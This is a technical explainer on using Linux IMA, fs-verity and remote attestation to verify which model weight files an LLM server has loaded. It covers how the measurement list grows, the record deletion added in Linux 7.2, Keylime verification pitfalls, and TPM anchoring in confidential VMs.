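The algorithm, block size and salt have to match the server's because they all affect the digest. Before Linux 6.3, fs-verity accepted only the machine's page size as the block size, so block sizes could differ between machines without anyone choosing them. On some Arm servers the page size is 64 KB. With blocks of that size, the example shard has 71,717 data blocks and a tree with only two levels, and its digest differs from that of the 4,096-byte version. Since 6.3, the block size can be any power of two from 1,024 bytes up to the smaller of the page size and the filesystem's block size, so a fleet can use 4,096 bytes everywhere.

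A copy of a file doesn't include its tree. If an administrator restores the shards from a backup or copies them to a second server with `rsync`, the copies are ordinary files, and IMA won't record them under a verity rule until someone enables fs-verity again. A publisher also can't ship a finished tree with a download, because the kernel always builds the tree itself. Whole filesystem images are an exception, because since Linux 5.12 programs can read a file's tree through a special call and copy it into an image they are building.

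fs-verity also has no opinion on whether the content is right. Anyone with write access to a shard can alter it and then enable fs-verity, and the kernel will protect the altered weights just as carefully as the genuine ones. Linux kernel documentation describes fs-verity on its own as a defence against accidental corruption only. To detect malicious changes, the verifier has to compare the digest with a reference value.

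### What does IMA add to fs-verity?

Zohar had requested a change that would let IMA check signatures appended to files. In September 2019, the day after Biggers submitted fs-verity for the same kernel release, Linus Torvalds, who decides what goes into the kernel, asked how Zohar's change differed from fs-verity or improved on it (Torvalds (2019), in *[GIT PULL] integrity subsystem updates for v5.4*). The kernel developers had discussed fs-verity at length, Android was apparently going to use it widely, and it didn't depend on any particular security model.

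Zohar (2019), in *[GIT PULL] integrity subsystem updates for v5.4*, described two main differences between IMA and fs-verity. IMA has a system-wide policy that administrators can tailor to their needs, and it covers both files that change and files that don't. IMA also checks a file before anyone can use it, whereas fs-verity doesn't check all of the data at first use. Zohar conceded that both approaches had "pros and cons".

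For a model server, the first answer is stronger. fs-verity protects a file on which somebody has enabled it, but it doesn't record which files the server opened or send anything to the TPM. If an intruder points the server to another directory, fs-verity doesn't detect the change, but IMA's policy causes the files opened there to appear on the measurement list.

With an ordinary appraise rule, a damaged shard stops the server before it starts. With fs-verity, a server that maps its weights can handle requests for days before a prompt requires the damaged block. But the ordinary rule's initial check doesn't cover blocks that the kernel reads again later, which for a mapped 140 GB file is most of them. An operator who wants both early detection and checks on later reads can use fs-verity and read every shard once before starting the server, for instance with `cat`, treating an input/output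 error as a failed check.

Torvalds's doubt does apply to the part of IMA that reads and hashes whole files. fs-verity is better suited to large files that never change, and the 2022 option lets IMA leave the hashing to it. Linux kernel documentation now divides the work the same way. fs-verity hashes individual files, and IMA's policy determines which files it covers and what happens to their digests.

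### Whole images: dm-verity and composefs

dm-verity uses the same kind of hash tree over an entire block device. An operator can build a read-only image that contains all 40 model files, and one root hash then covers their contents, names and directory. Any filesystem that Linux can mount read-only will do, including XFS. Since Linux 5.15, the kernel can record the root hash as critical data when someone sets up the device, so the `CRITICAL_DATA` rule in the worked policy already covers it.

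A dm-verity image suits a model that changes rarely, because even a corrected chat template requires a new image. Linux kernel documentation recommends dm-verity for read-only filesystems and fs-verity for files that people update separately on a writable one. Under an ordinary measure rule, IMA still hashes each file in full on a dm-verity device. Excluding the filesystem by its UUID would save that time, but an intruder could then give the same UUID to another filesystem and keep unmeasured weights there. An ext4 image whose files have fs-verity avoids both problems, because a verity rule records each file without hashing it in full.

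composefs builds a read-only directory tree out of separate files. A small image holds the names, permissions and fs-verity digests, and the contents are in a common store, where each file is named after its digest. Two versions of a model that differ only in the chat template can share all 30 shards on disk. When a process opens a file, overlayfs can compare the stored file's fs-verity digest with the one in the image, so the digest of the image vouches for the whole model. The store has to be on a filesystem with fs-verity, and the policy has to record the image file when the mount tool opens it. The model files themselves are overlay files, so a verity rule for them probably has the same problem as with container images.

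## Why does the measurement list grow, and how can it be shortened?

Every record, whether it holds a file hash or an fs-verity digest, stays in kernel memory until the next reboot, unless somebody deletes it with a feature that Linux 7.2 introduced. The kernel leaves out a record that it already has, so the list grows with the number of different files, however often the server loads them. On most model servers, this keeps the list from growing without limit, even when they swap models all day. A careless rule that covers temporary files can add more records than a thousand new models a day would.

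### When the kernel adds a record

Hallyn, Sailer and Zohar, in *ima_queue.c*, put every new record through the same five steps, here in Linux 6.19.8:

1. The kernel takes a lock that covers the whole list.
2. If it has already suspended measurement for a shutdown or a kexec, it stops.
3. It looks for an earlier record with the same template digest and the same register in a hash table, an index that saves it from searching the whole list. If it finds one, it stops.
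4. It appends the record to the list and adds it to the hash table.
5. It extends the register.

The template digest covers both the file's digest and its path, so a record counts as a repeat only if both match those of an earlier record. The table applies this rule to two 40-file models, A and B, each in its own directory, on a server that has just booted.

| Event, in order | New records |
|---|---|
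| The server loads A | 40 |
| The server loads B | 40 |
| The server loads A again | 0 |
| An operator downloads A again to the same directory, and the server loads it | 0 |
| An operator corrects A's chat template, and the server loads A | 1 |
| An operator copies A to a new directory, and the server loads the copy | 40 |

The kernel may have to hash A's files again in the third and fourth rows, but it stops at step 3 each time. An operator who rotates 20 such models a thousand times a day adds at most 800 records between two reboots. New fine-tunes, adapters and training checkpoints add records because their contents are new, and old files add records when they appear under new names. If vLLM streams the weights and puts its local copies of the small files in a temporary directory with a random name, every start can add about ten records for files that haven't changed.

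Violations skip step 3, so the kernel records each one even if the list already contains identical entries. A deployment script that overwrites weights while the server has them open can therefore lengthen the list even if it only alternates between two versions.

If the TPM returns an error in step 5, the record is already in the list, and the kernel logs the error without removing the record. The register then lacks a digest that the list contains, so the replay fails until the next reboot.

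### A history since boot

If the server loads model A, then B, then A again, the last model on the list is B. The list shows what the server has opened since boot, so a verifier that treats the newest records as the current state will identify the wrong model.

Sugandhi (2021), in *IMA: support for duplicate measurement records*, describes the same problem. If a value changes from v#1 to v#2 and back to v#1, an attestation service would conclude that v#2 is current. Sugandhi's commit added the build option `CONFIG_IMA_DISABLE_HTABLE`, which removes the duplicate check. The option is off by default, and an administrator has to build a kernel to enable it.

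The option works well for a file that someone overwrites in place, because each change makes the kernel hash the file again and so reach the five steps. It is less effective for models in separate directories, because the integrity cache may still mark A's files as measured when the server returns to A, and the kernel then doesn't try to add a record. Unmounting the model filesystem between swaps discards those marks. On the example server, this adds 93 seconds of hashing per swap with ordinary file hashes, but only a fraction of a second with fs-verity. Combining the option with fs-verity and a remount at each swap therefore gives a usable log of loads.

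Without the check, the list also fills with unwanted records. Sugandhi's commit mentions files whose inodes the kernel has dropped and files that exist on several filesystems. On a FUSE mount, where the kernel measures a file at every open, eight workers that each open 40 files would add 320 records per start.

An administrator can also see locally, without a special kernel, when the kernel has measured a known file again. With the boot option `integrity_audit=1`, the kernel writes a message with the cause `hash_exists` to the audit log whenever it stops at step 3. These messages are not proof to a remote party.

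### The size of a record

Hallyn and colleagues include a function that calculates how many bytes a record takes up in the binary version of the list. For the first weight shard of the example model, in the default `ima-ng` format, the sum is:

4 (register) + 20 (template digest) + 4 (length of the template's name) + 6 (`ima-ng`) + 4 (length of the data) + 101 (the data) = 139 bytes

The 101 bytes are the input to the template digest calculated earlier. With a SHA-256 file digest, a record therefore takes 87 bytes plus the length of the path. The records for the 30 shards take 4,170 bytes and those for the ten small files take 1,245, so the whole 140 GB model adds 5,415 bytes to the list.

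The kernel's working copy is larger because it stores the fields separately and keeps a template digest for each TPM bank. Adding up the structures in the source code gives an estimate of roughly 450 bytes per record for a 64-bit kernel with a SHA-1 and a SHA-256 bank. Longer paths or more banks increase the size.

| What is new each day | Records | Binary list | Kernel memory |
|---|---|---|---|
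| 10 models of 40 files | 400 | 54 KB | 0.2 MB |
| 1,000 models of 40 files | 40,000 | 5.4 MB | 18 MB |
| 1,000 LoRA adapters of two files | 2,000 | 0.3 MB | 0.9 MB |
| 20 logs that change and that someone reads every minute | 28,800 | 3.3 MB | 13 MB |
| One temporary file per second | 86,400 | 9.2 MB | 39 MB |

The growth in the first row is harmless. After a year without a reboot, ten new models a day would take up 66 MB of kernel memory on a machine that needs hundreds of gigabytes for its weights. The second row is close to the hardware's limit for models of this size, because at 93 seconds per model, one core would need almost 26 hours to hash a day's worth. A service that loads a thousand new items a day probably loads adapters, as in the third row.

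The last two rows show the effect of a rule such as `measure func=FILE_CHECK mask=^MAY_READ` with no further condition. One program that writes and reads back a temporary file every second adds more than twice as many records as a thousand complete models. Reading a log file after it has changed adds a new digest each time, and sometimes a violation.

So the warning about unlimited growth is correct for broad rules and long uptimes. Zohar (2026) similarly writes in *integrity*, the pull request for Linux 7.2, that the list "can grow large depending on policy".

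### The cost of a long list

After 30 days, the list on the server with 1,000 new models a day would hold 1.2 million records, which would take up about 540 MB in the kernel and 162 MB in binary form.

Replaying all 1.2 million records requires about a fifth of a second of hashing at the SHA-256 speed assumed earlier, since each record needs two hashes of short inputs. Sending the records is a larger burden, because a verifier that requests the full list every minute would receive 2.7 MB per second from this one server.

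A verifier can avoid rechecking most of the list without any change to the kernel. Zohar (2025), in *IMA event log trimming*, gives the example of Keylime, an open-source attestation system. Its verifier stores the number of records it has checked and the register value at that point, so afterwards it needs only the newer records.

Inside the kernel, a long list slows down step 3 a little. According to the Linux kernel's *security/integrity, branch v7.2-rc3* (2026), the hash table has 1,024 buckets. With 1.2 million records, the kernel compares each new record with nearly 1,200 others. This should take well under a millisecond, and the TPM extend that follows takes longer.

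### Carrying the list across a kexec

The TPM doesn't reset when a machine restarts by kexec, so PCR 10 keeps its value. The new kernel therefore needs the old records for the replay to work. A kernel built with `CONFIG_IMA_KEXEC` copies them into a block of memory that the new kernel reads. Without this option, the old records are lost but PCR 10 still includes them, so the replay fails.

The old kernel reserves the memory block for the measurement list when an administrator loads the new kernel image, which can be long before the restart. By default, it adds half a page for records that arrive in between. With 4,096-byte pages, this is enough for the records of 14 shards. Rounding up to whole pages may add a little more space, but the 5,415 bytes for one new 40-file model will often not fit, and the new kernel's list will then lack the last records. The build option `CONFIG_IMA_KEXEC_EXTRA_MEMORY_KB`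 sets the extra space, and a value of 64 leaves room for about 470 records. It also helps to load the image immediately before the restart and not to swap models in between.

According to an April 2025 commit to the Linux kernel's *ima_queue.c*, the reserved memory may be too small. The commit makes the kernel add two critical-data records, `kexec_load` and `kexec_execute`, each giving the size of the reserved memory, the size of the list and the number of records at that point. A verifier can use these figures to work out whether records are missing.

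Kexec also makes the list grow. The new kernel puts the old records on its list but not in its hash table, as Hallyn and colleagues' code shows, so it records every file again the next time the file is used. If the example server reads 5,000 Python modules and its owner updates the kernel by kexec every week, this adds over 260,000 repeat records a year, compared with 146,000 records from ten new models a day.

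### Shortening the list without deleting anything

The first remedy is to find out which files the records are for. This command counts them by directory:

```
sudo cut -d' ' -f5 /sys/kernel/security/ima/ascii_runtime_measurements |
  cut -d/ -f1-3 | sort | uniq -c | sort -rn | head
```

If `/var/log` or a temporary directory is near the top, the policy needs a narrower rule or a `dont_measure` line before the rule that matched. The worked policy for the example server already excludes its logs and compile caches. A new policy does not remove existing records, so the list gets shorter only after a reboot.

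A deployment tool that names each release's directory by date and time adds 40 records per release, even if only the chat template has changed. The directory's name should depend on the model's version instead, so that reinstalling a version gives the same paths. Editing files in place would save 39 of these records, or about 5 KB, which isn't worth losing the protection against violations and mixed versions that a separate directory provides.

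Hard links avoid the choice. An operator can build the new version's directory from links to the old shards and put only the changed file there as a new file:

```
cp -al /models/example-70b-v1 /models/.incoming/example-70b-v2
cp --remove-destination new_template.jinja \
  /models/.incoming/example-70b-v2/chat_template.jinja
mv -T /models/.incoming/example-70b-v2 /models/example-70b-v2
```

Without `--remove-destination`, `cp` would write through the link and change the old version too. Since hard links share an inode, the kernel normally doesn't hash the shards again or add records for them, and the list still shows them under the old directory.

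Rules like these are enough for a server that reboots every month or two for kernel updates. Deletion is for machines with little memory, very long uptimes or rules that have to be broad.

### Deletion in Linux 7.2

In Linux 6.19.8, the comment at the top of `ima_queue.c` still describes the list as append-only. Linux 7.2 came out on 16 August 2026, according to Linux Journal's *Linux Kernel 7.2 Officially Released with Cache-Aware Scheduling* (2026). Since that version, the kernel can remove records from its memory at the request of user space if it was built with `CONFIG_IMA_STAGING`, which is off by default. A kernel with this option has a second set of list files in `/sys/kernel/security/ima`, with names ending in `_staged`.

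Linux kernel documentation describes two methods. The first, staging with confirmation, moves the whole list aside, lets a program save it and then deletes it. In a root shell, it looks like this:

```
d=/sys/kernel/security/ima
p=/var/lib/ima-pieces/000001.bin
exec 3<> $d/binary_runtime_measurements_staged
echo A >&3
cat <&3 > $p && sync $p && echo D >&3
exec 3>&-
```

1. The third line opens the staged list for reading and writing, and keeps it open until the last line. This locks out other programs.
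2. With `A`, the kernel takes the list's lock, moves all records to the staged list by changing a few pointers, and releases the lock. This takes the same short time for a hundred records as for a million. New records go to the live list, which is now empty.
3. `cat` saves the staged records to a file, and `sync` makes sure that they are on the disk.
4. With `D`, the kernel detaches the staged list and frees its memory after it has released the lock.

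If the program crashes before writing `D`, the staged records stay readable in the kernel. The kernel rejects another `A` until someone deletes them.

The second method deletes the first N records of the live list without a separate confirmation. A program reads the list, decides on N and writes the number to the ordinary list file:

```
exec 3<> $d/binary_runtime_measurements
cat <&3 > $p && sync $p
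# replay the saved records and find N, for example 5080
echo 5080 >&3
exec 3>&-
```

Sassu (2026), in *ima: Support staging and deleting N measurements records*, explains why it is useful to delete only the first N records. A program can't take a TPM quote and read the list at the same instant, so the list usually contains a few records that the quote doesn't cover yet. Those records can stay in the kernel until the next quote. The kernel walks to record N without the lock, holds the lock only while it cuts the list there, and frees the old part afterwards.

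Both methods require root's `CAP_SYS_ADMIN` privilege. The list files allow either any number of readers or one writer, so nobody can shorten the list while somebody else is reading it. A monitoring tool that keeps the list open for reading therefore blocks every deletion.

An agent, the program on the server that answers a verifier's requests, should react to these errors:

| Request | Error | Meaning |
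|---|---|---|
| `A` | File exists | Someone has staged records and not deleted them |
| `A` | No such file or directory | The live list is empty |
| `A` | Permission denied | The kernel has suspended measurement |
| `D` | No such file or directory | There are no staged records |
| `D` or N | Stale file handle | The new kernel will receive these records after a kexec |
| N | No such file or directory | The list has fewer than N records |
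| N | Invalid argument | N is zero, or the kernel started with `ima_flush_htable` |

The fifth row prevents duplicate records after a kexec. The old kernel copies the staged records to the new one, followed by the live records. If an agent has just saved the staged records and then gets "Stale file handle", it should discard its copy, or the same records will appear twice when it joins the pieces. The old kernel doesn't copy records it has already deleted, so deleting records shortly before loading the new kernel image also reduces the size of the memory block for the kexec.

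### How much memory deletion frees

By default, deleting records frees only part of their memory. The kernel deletes each record's path and file digest but keeps the template digests and the hash table entry so that it can still detect duplicates. By the estimate above, about 320 of the 450 bytes per record stay in memory. For the server with 1.2 million records, deletion would free about 150 MB of 540 MB.

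The boot option `ima_flush_htable` makes the kernel free everything. *ima: Add support for flushing the hash table when staging measurements* (Sassu, 2026) explains that the kernel then starts a new, empty hash table at each `D`, so if it measures a file again later, it adds a record that is already in one of the saved pieces. It still avoids duplicates within the current list. On the example server this would add few records, because most files keep their "measured" mark and the kernel doesn't look them up in the hash table.

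The `ima_flush_htable` option doesn't work with the second method, deleting N records, because the kernel would have to remove the records from the hash table one by one while holding the lock, and no new measurement could finish in the meantime. An operator who is short of memory should therefore use staging with `ima_flush_htable`. If the aim is mainly to keep the list short for the agent and the verifier, deleting N records is simpler.

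### Staging or trimming?

Linux 7.2 has two methods for shortening the list because two groups of developers couldn't agree on one. In late 2025, Roberto Sassu of Huawei proposed staging the entire list and then deleting it. Gregory Lumen and Steven Chen of Microsoft wanted user space to specify how many records the kernel should trim.

Lumen (2025), in *ima: Add support for staging measurements for deletion*, objected that staging added unnecessary complexity to the kernel, because programs could achieve the same with trimming as long as the kernel controlled who had the list open. Lumen also objected that staging could lose records. If a kexec happened after an agent had staged the list but before it had finished copying it, neither the agent nor the new kernel would have the complete list.

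Sassu replied that in the trimming proposal of that time, the kernel locked the list and walked through it twice, once to let the agent read it and once to trim it. The agent also discarded the records after N, which it had already read, and had to read them again next time. Staging only swapped two list heads under the lock. For kexec, Sassu at first made user space responsible for not staging at the wrong moment, but within a day offered to have the kernel carry the staged records over. Chen (2025) answered that trimming could be at least as fast as staging and had never had the kexec problem.

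In *IMA event log trimming* (2025), Zohar, the maintainer who had to decide between the proposals, wrote that they differ mainly in how long the kernel locks the list. This matters because no program can open a new measured file during that time. It is a real concern on a model server, where a worker opening a new shard has to wait for the lock. Staging locks the list for less time, an advantage Chen missed by timing the whole trimming operation. But Zohar also wrote to Sassu that the benefit of a separate staging step was unclear, because an agent can read the list before trimming it without losing anything.

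The argument moved to machines with several agents in January 2026, when Chen described a case with three. Agent A stages a list, agent B reads it, and A deletes it. Agent C then stages a new list, and B deletes it as if it were the old one. Sassu answered that an agent should keep the file open for writing from the first step to the last, as the scripts above do.

As a safeguard, Chen's next version required the agent to state T, the total number of records trimmed since boot, along with N, and the kernel refused to trim if T was out of date. Sassu replied that this didn't solve the case where two agents hold quotes that cover different numbers of records. If the agent with the longer quote trims first, the other can no longer read the newest records that its own quote covers. Sassu proposed a single program that collects all records and serves every agent on the machine. Sassu also said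 in that reply that trimming could be acceptable if the kernel found the cutting point without the lock.

The merged version does this. Sassu (2026), in *ima: Exporting and deleting IMA measurement records from kernel memory*, credits Chen with the idea of finding the point without the lock and Lumen with the request to keep staged records across a kexec. These two changes resolved most of the original objections, because both methods now hold the lock only briefly and neither loses records at a kexec. Lumen was right that carrying the records over would make the staging code larger, and Sassu's point about several agents still applies to the second method. The kernel's documentation warns that if two agents each calculate N from the same list and both delete that many records, the second deletes records that no agent has saved.

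Some participants in the discussion wanted the kernel to publish how many records it had trimmed, or the register value at that point, but the suggestion wasn't adopted. It would have let an operator tell an unexpected deletion from tampering, and let a verifier check the remaining records even if the earlier ones were gone. Sassu preferred to leave such bookkeeping to user space, and Zohar's pull request lists a new critical-data record among the reasons for rejecting some approaches. On Linux 7.2, the replay therefore fails whether a piece of the list is lost or the list is forged, and a verifier can't tell which happened.

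### Why existing verifiers fail

Deleting records doesn't change PCR 10, so after the kernel deletes the first 5,120 records, the register still depends on all of them. A verifier that starts at zero and replays only the live list gets a different value and must treat the machine as compromised. Zohar raised this with both sides in December 2025, writing that existing verifiers "will obviously fail to match the PCRs" after a trim, and therefore asked for a build option, which became `CONFIG_IMA_STAGING`. An operator should turn on deletion only after changing the agent, because a distribution's current agent probably reads only the ordinary list file.

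An intruder who deletes the records of an altered model without saving them causes the same failure, and it lasts until the machine reboots.

### How an agent saves and joins the pieces

The agent has to present the saved pieces and the live list to the verifier as if nothing had been deleted. This applies, for example, to an agent that uses staging on the example server.

1. The verifier sends a random number, and the agent gets a quote from the TPM.
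2. The agent stages the list, saves its 5,120 records as the first piece and deletes them from the kernel. The quote has to come first. Otherwise it could cover records that arrived after the staging and that the piece doesn't contain.
3. The agent replays the piece and finds that the register value matches the quote after record 5,080. The server opened 40 more files between the quote and the staging.
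4. It sends the quote and the first 5,080 records, and keeps the other 40 for later.
5. At the next request, it gets a new quote and stages 25 new records as the second piece. It continues the replay from record 5,081, first through the 40 and then through the 25, and the value matches after 60 of them. It sends these 60 and keeps five.

A verifier that has stored its position can continue from record 5,080, but a different verifier, or the same one after losing its data, needs all 5,140 records. The kernel's documentation therefore advises that the agent keep everything it has saved since boot and let the verifier choose where to start.

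With the second method, the agent sends the first 5,080 records and deletes only those from the kernel, so the other 40 are still on the live list at the next request. James Bottomley, another kernel developer, preferred this method in an exchange that Zohar quotes, arguing that keeping parts of the log in two places is more error-prone. Zohar replied that somebody has to save the complete list anyway to support several verifiers.

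The pieces can be stored on an ordinary disk or on another machine. The only way to recover from losing a piece is to reboot, so it is worth keeping a second copy elsewhere, which takes only a few megabytes. If the agent restarts and finds staged records in the kernel, it should compare them with its newest piece before saving them, because it may have already saved them and crashed before deleting them.

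An agent must put pieces from before a kexec in front of the new list, but not those from before a reboot. Linux's boot ID changes in both cases, so the agent can't use it to tell them apart. The TPM's reset counter, which `tpm2_readclock` prints, changes only when the TPM resets, which happens on a reboot but not on a kexec. The agent can put the counter's value in the name of the directory that holds the pieces.

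An administrator can check the result with `evmctl`, which replays a list and compares it with the TPM's current registers:

```
cat /var/lib/ima-pieces/*.bin $d/binary_runtime_measurements > /root/full.bin
evmctl ima_measurement /root/full.bin
evmctl ima_measurement $d/binary_runtime_measurements
```

The first `evmctl` command should report a match unless the kernel added a record in the meantime, in which case retrying is enough. The second reads only the live list, so it should fail, as an unmodified verifier would. Under the built-in `tcb` policy, root's reads of the pieces match a measure rule and add a record for each new piece, so their filesystem is worth excluding from measurement.

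## What can a remote verifier conclude from the records?

If every check succeeds, a verifier can conclude that since the last boot, some process on the example server has opened files with the published contents of all 30 shards and the ten small files. Most customers instead want to know whether that model wrote the answer they just received. How close the records come to showing this depends mostly on the server's code and on what else the machine has done since it booted.

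### One verification of the example server

Suppose the example server has booted, loaded the worked policy and started its model once. The verifier has the public half of the TPM's signing key, and the manufacturer's certificate confirms that the key belongs to a real chip. Without this certificate, anyone could run a TPM in software and sign whatever register values they wanted, and the verifier couldn't tell.

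The verifier sends a random number, requests a quote over PCRs 0 to 10, and checks the signature and the number in the reply. A TPM 2.0 quote over several registers contains a single digest of all their values:

quoted digest = H(PCR 0 || PCR 1 || … || PCR 10)

The agent sends the values of PCRs 0 to 9 with the quote, since these normally stay the same after boot. The verifier calculates PCR 10 by replaying the list. After each record, it puts its own value for PCR 10 into the formula and tests whether the result equals the quoted digest. It has to calculate every template digest from the record's fields. If it used the ones in the list, an intruder could change a shard's file digest, leave the template digest unchanged, and still pass the test.

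In this example the list has 5,145 records, and the match comes after record 5,143. The last two records are for files that a process opened after the quote. The IMA documentation advises verifiers to discard such extra records rather than count them as a failure. According to the same documentation, sending a separate reading of PCR 10 is not useful, because the register may change between the quote and the reading.

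The verifier next checks the boot state. The `boot_aggregate` record must equal the hash of the ten values that the agent sent, and those values must be the expected ones for this firmware, boot loader, kernel and command line. Keylime's *Attestation Security* describes how a typical server produces them, with the firmware measuring the boot loader and the boot loader measuring the kernel. If the verifier doesn't recognize the kernel, it stops there, because a modified kernel can record any digest.

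The verifier then looks for the policy, either in an `ima_policy_loaded` record or as the digest of the policy file. The policy must contain the agreed rules, and no other policy may follow it. Files that user 990 opened before the policy took effect may be missing from the list.

The remaining work is to look up digests. The counts here are invented but realistic:

| Records | Number | Source of the expected value |
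|---|---|---|
| `boot_aggregate` | 1 | The quoted boot registers |
| Policy and other kernel state | 6 | The agreed policy and settings |
| Weight shards | 30 | The model's publisher |
| Tokenizer, chat template, configuration | 10 | The model's publisher |
| Programs, libraries, drivers | 596 | The distributor and the GPU vendor |
| Python files and local settings | 4,500 | Package builders and the operator |

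The verifier must check that all 40 model files are on the list, because otherwise it would accept a server that never opened the model. It must also check that the list contains no unknown records, or it would miss an adapter.

The verifier also needs to check that all 40 digests come from the same version of the model. A verifier that keeps one pool of approved digests for all versions would accept new weights with last year's chat template.

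Some local files, such as `/etc/hosts` and the library cache `/etc/ld.so.cache`, differ from machine to machine. The verifier can request copies of them, confirm that their hashes match the records, and inspect the contents.

### Missing shards, unknown digests, violations and zeros

| Finding | Possible harmless cause | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| One shard is missing | The server is still loading | Check again after start-up, and reject if it is still missing |
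| A digest has no reference value | A new version or a partial download | Reject until someone identifies the file |
| A template digest is all zeros (a violation) | A download in progress | Extend with all ones, and stop relying on ordinary file hashes |
| Only the file digest is all zeros | Direct I/O | Treat the file's contents as unknown from this record on |

A server can't run the example model without shard 17. If the shard's digest never appears in the records, the server either got those weights in a way that IMA didn't record, such as over the network, or is running a different model.

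An unknown digest stays on the measurement list until the next reboot. The operator can supply the file for the verifier to examine, but can't remove the record. If the operator explains that the digest came from a partial download that was later completed, the verifier might accept this, since cutting off a copy of the genuine shard at the same length produces the same digest.

Violations are harder to dismiss because nobody can prove which file they concern. The all-ones value doesn't depend on the path, so an intruder could change the path in a violation record from a weight shard to a log file without making the replay fail. A harmless-looking path is therefore not a good reason to ignore a violation. Records with the `verity` label are still good evidence after a violation elsewhere, because nobody can open those shards for writing.

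Recent kernels add no record for a shard that lacks an fs-verity digest, so the verifier will find that shard missing from the measurement list, even though the IMA documentation lists a missing digest among the violations.

### Where reference values come from

Publishers of open models usually post SHA-256 digests of their weight files, and Hugging Face displays them for large files. Hugging Face keeps most small text files in ordinary Git storage, which identifies each file by a SHA-1 hash of a short header followed by the file's contents. That hash won't match an IMA record, so the verifier has to download the small files and hash them itself.

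Anyone who can edit a web page can change the digests listed on it. A signature ties the list to its publisher. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a format in which one signature covers a list of all of a model's files and their hashes. The list can include the tokenizer and configuration as well as the weights, which solves the problem of mixed versions. The signature is in a separate file, so publishers don't have to change or repackage the model. HiddenLayer, a security company that helped write the specification, reports that NVIDIA's NGC catalog and Google's Kaggle are adopting it.

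The digests in a signed list don't always match IMA's. Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), a program that creates and checks such signatures, can hash either whole files or pieces of files. IMA hashes whole files, so digests of pieces are no use as reference values, and neither are those from an algorithm that the kernel doesn't offer. The verifier can avoid the problem by downloading the model once, checking the signature and then calculating the digests it needs:

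```
model_signing verify example-70b --signature model.sig \
  --identity "$identity" --identity_provider "$provider"
cd example-70b && sha256sum * > ../example-70b.sha256
```

The signer's identity matters as much as the signature, because anyone can sign an altered model under their own name. With Sigstore's own signing method, every signature goes into a public, append-only log. Publishers who watch the log can discover that someone else has signed a model in their name.

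The distributor's packages are the natural source of expected digests for the programs. Python packages in the common wheel format contain a `RECORD` file with the SHA-256 digest of every file in the package, in base64. These digests cover the source and compiled libraries of PyTorch and vLLM, but not the `.pyc` files that Python generates after installation. Verifiers can generate the `.pyc` files themselves with the same Python version and the `checked-hash` option from the policy section.

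An operator's private fine-tune has no outside publisher, so the customer has only the operator's word for what the file contains. The customer can still learn that the server opened the same file today as last month, which is useful. Imamura (2026) writes in *Attestable Audit* that a verifier with only a digest learns that "something with this digest is running". Imamura's proposal for such models is discussed below.

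### How Keylime checks the list

Keylime, the open-source attestation system mentioned earlier, does most of this work automatically. Its verifier regularly requests quotes from an agent on each server and compares new records with a runtime policy. This is a JSON file and has nothing to do with the kernel's IMA policy. For the example server it would contain entries like these:

```
"digests": {
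  "/models/example-70b/model-00001-of-00030.safetensors": ["94af…2e61"],
  "/models/example-70b/tokenizer.json": ["5c90…d3e4"]
},
"excludes": ["^/var/cache/vllm/.*"]
```

Keylime's *Runtime Integrity Monitoring* explains that if a file isn't in the policy or has the wrong digest, the verifier marks the server as failed and stops polling it. In the documentation's test, one unknown script among 781 good records caused this failure.

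Several details can mislead the operator of a model server:

- The sample IMA policy in Keylime's documentation has no `FILE_CHECK` rule, so the kernel doesn't record weights, tokenizers or Python source under it. The sample also excludes tmpfs and overlayfs for every hook. A server with this policy can pass every check with any model.
- The runtime policy has no field for files that must appear. Keylime rejects an unknown shard but doesn't detect a missing one, so the operator needs a separate check for the 40 digests.
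- Keylime doesn't check the digest of a file whose path matches `excludes`. An expression such as `/models/.*`, added to stop false alarms after an update, approves any weights in that directory.
- Keylime's tools can build a runtime policy from a running server's measurement list. This approves whatever weights the server happened to have. The documentation recommends building policies in a secure environment, ideally on a computer with no network connection.

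Keylime can also accept files by signature if the records contain signatures, so an operator doesn't need to update the policy for each new file. But according to the documentation, signatures don't protect against renaming a file or replacing it with another signed version. For example, Keylime would accept an old tokenizer with a valid signature in place of the current one.

After the initial check, Keylime's verifier continues from its stored position and register value. A model server that has finished loading may produce no new records for days, and the verifier then only has to confirm that PCR 10 hasn't changed. Start-up is more difficult because the server may import hundreds of Python files between the quote and the moment the agent reads the list. Older Keylime code allowed at most one new record when the register hadn't changed. AlmaLinux's *Fix log evaluation on quick succession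 execution* removes this limit because, according to its comment, the register can lag several records behind the list. If a server fails attestation only while loading a model, a missing fix of this kind is a likely cause.

In its usual mode, Keylime's verifier connects to the server, which many firewalls prevent. Keylime's *Push-Model Attestation* describes an experimental mode in which the agent makes the connection. The verifier gives one of two reasons for a failed attestation, `broken_evidence_chain` or `policy_violation`. Judging by the names, a missing part of the list should produce the first and an unknown adapter the second, which would save the operator some investigation. An intruder gains little by silencing the agent, because if the agent sends nothing for five times the configured interval, the verifier refuses further attestations until the agent registers again or an administrator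 intervenes.

### What anchors the list in a confidential virtual machine

In an ordinary virtual machine, the host's software usually provides the virtual TPM. Red Hat's *Ensuring system integrity with Keylime* warns that the measurements then depend on the host's integrity. If the company that serves the model also runs the host, a quote from such a TPM proves little to a customer.

In a confidential virtual machine, such as one using AMD's SEV-SNP or Intel's TDX, the processor encrypts the machine's memory and protects it from the host. The processor also signs a report containing a digest of the machine's initial memory, and a remote party can check the signature against the manufacturer's certificates. IMA then covers the files that the machine opens later, but its list still needs a register that neither the host nor software inside the virtual machine can set to a chosen value.

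One solution is a virtual TPM inside the protected machine. On SEV-SNP, as Imamura describes, it can run at a privilege level that neither the guest's operating system nor the host can reach. Unmodified IMA extends PCR 10 as usual. The verifier has to check that the processor's report covers the virtual TPM's code and signing key, because otherwise a TPM elsewhere could have signed the quote.

Each TDX machine has four runtime measurement registers (RTMRs) of its own, which software can extend but not set, and the processor includes them in its signed quote. Intel's *Runtime Integrity Measurement and Attestation in a Trust Domain* proposes using one of them in place of PCR 10. RTMR values are calculated the same way as PCR values, but always with SHA-384.

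Intel's version adds a driver and a function named `ima_rtmr_extend` to the kernel, and its measurement list contains SHA-384 template digests instead of the usual SHA-1. The verifier therefore needs changes too. Keylime's runtime policy format, for example, permits only SHA-1 template digests. Keylime also doesn't check whether a machine is really running under TDX. Intel recommends its own attestation service, Intel Trust Authority, for that check.

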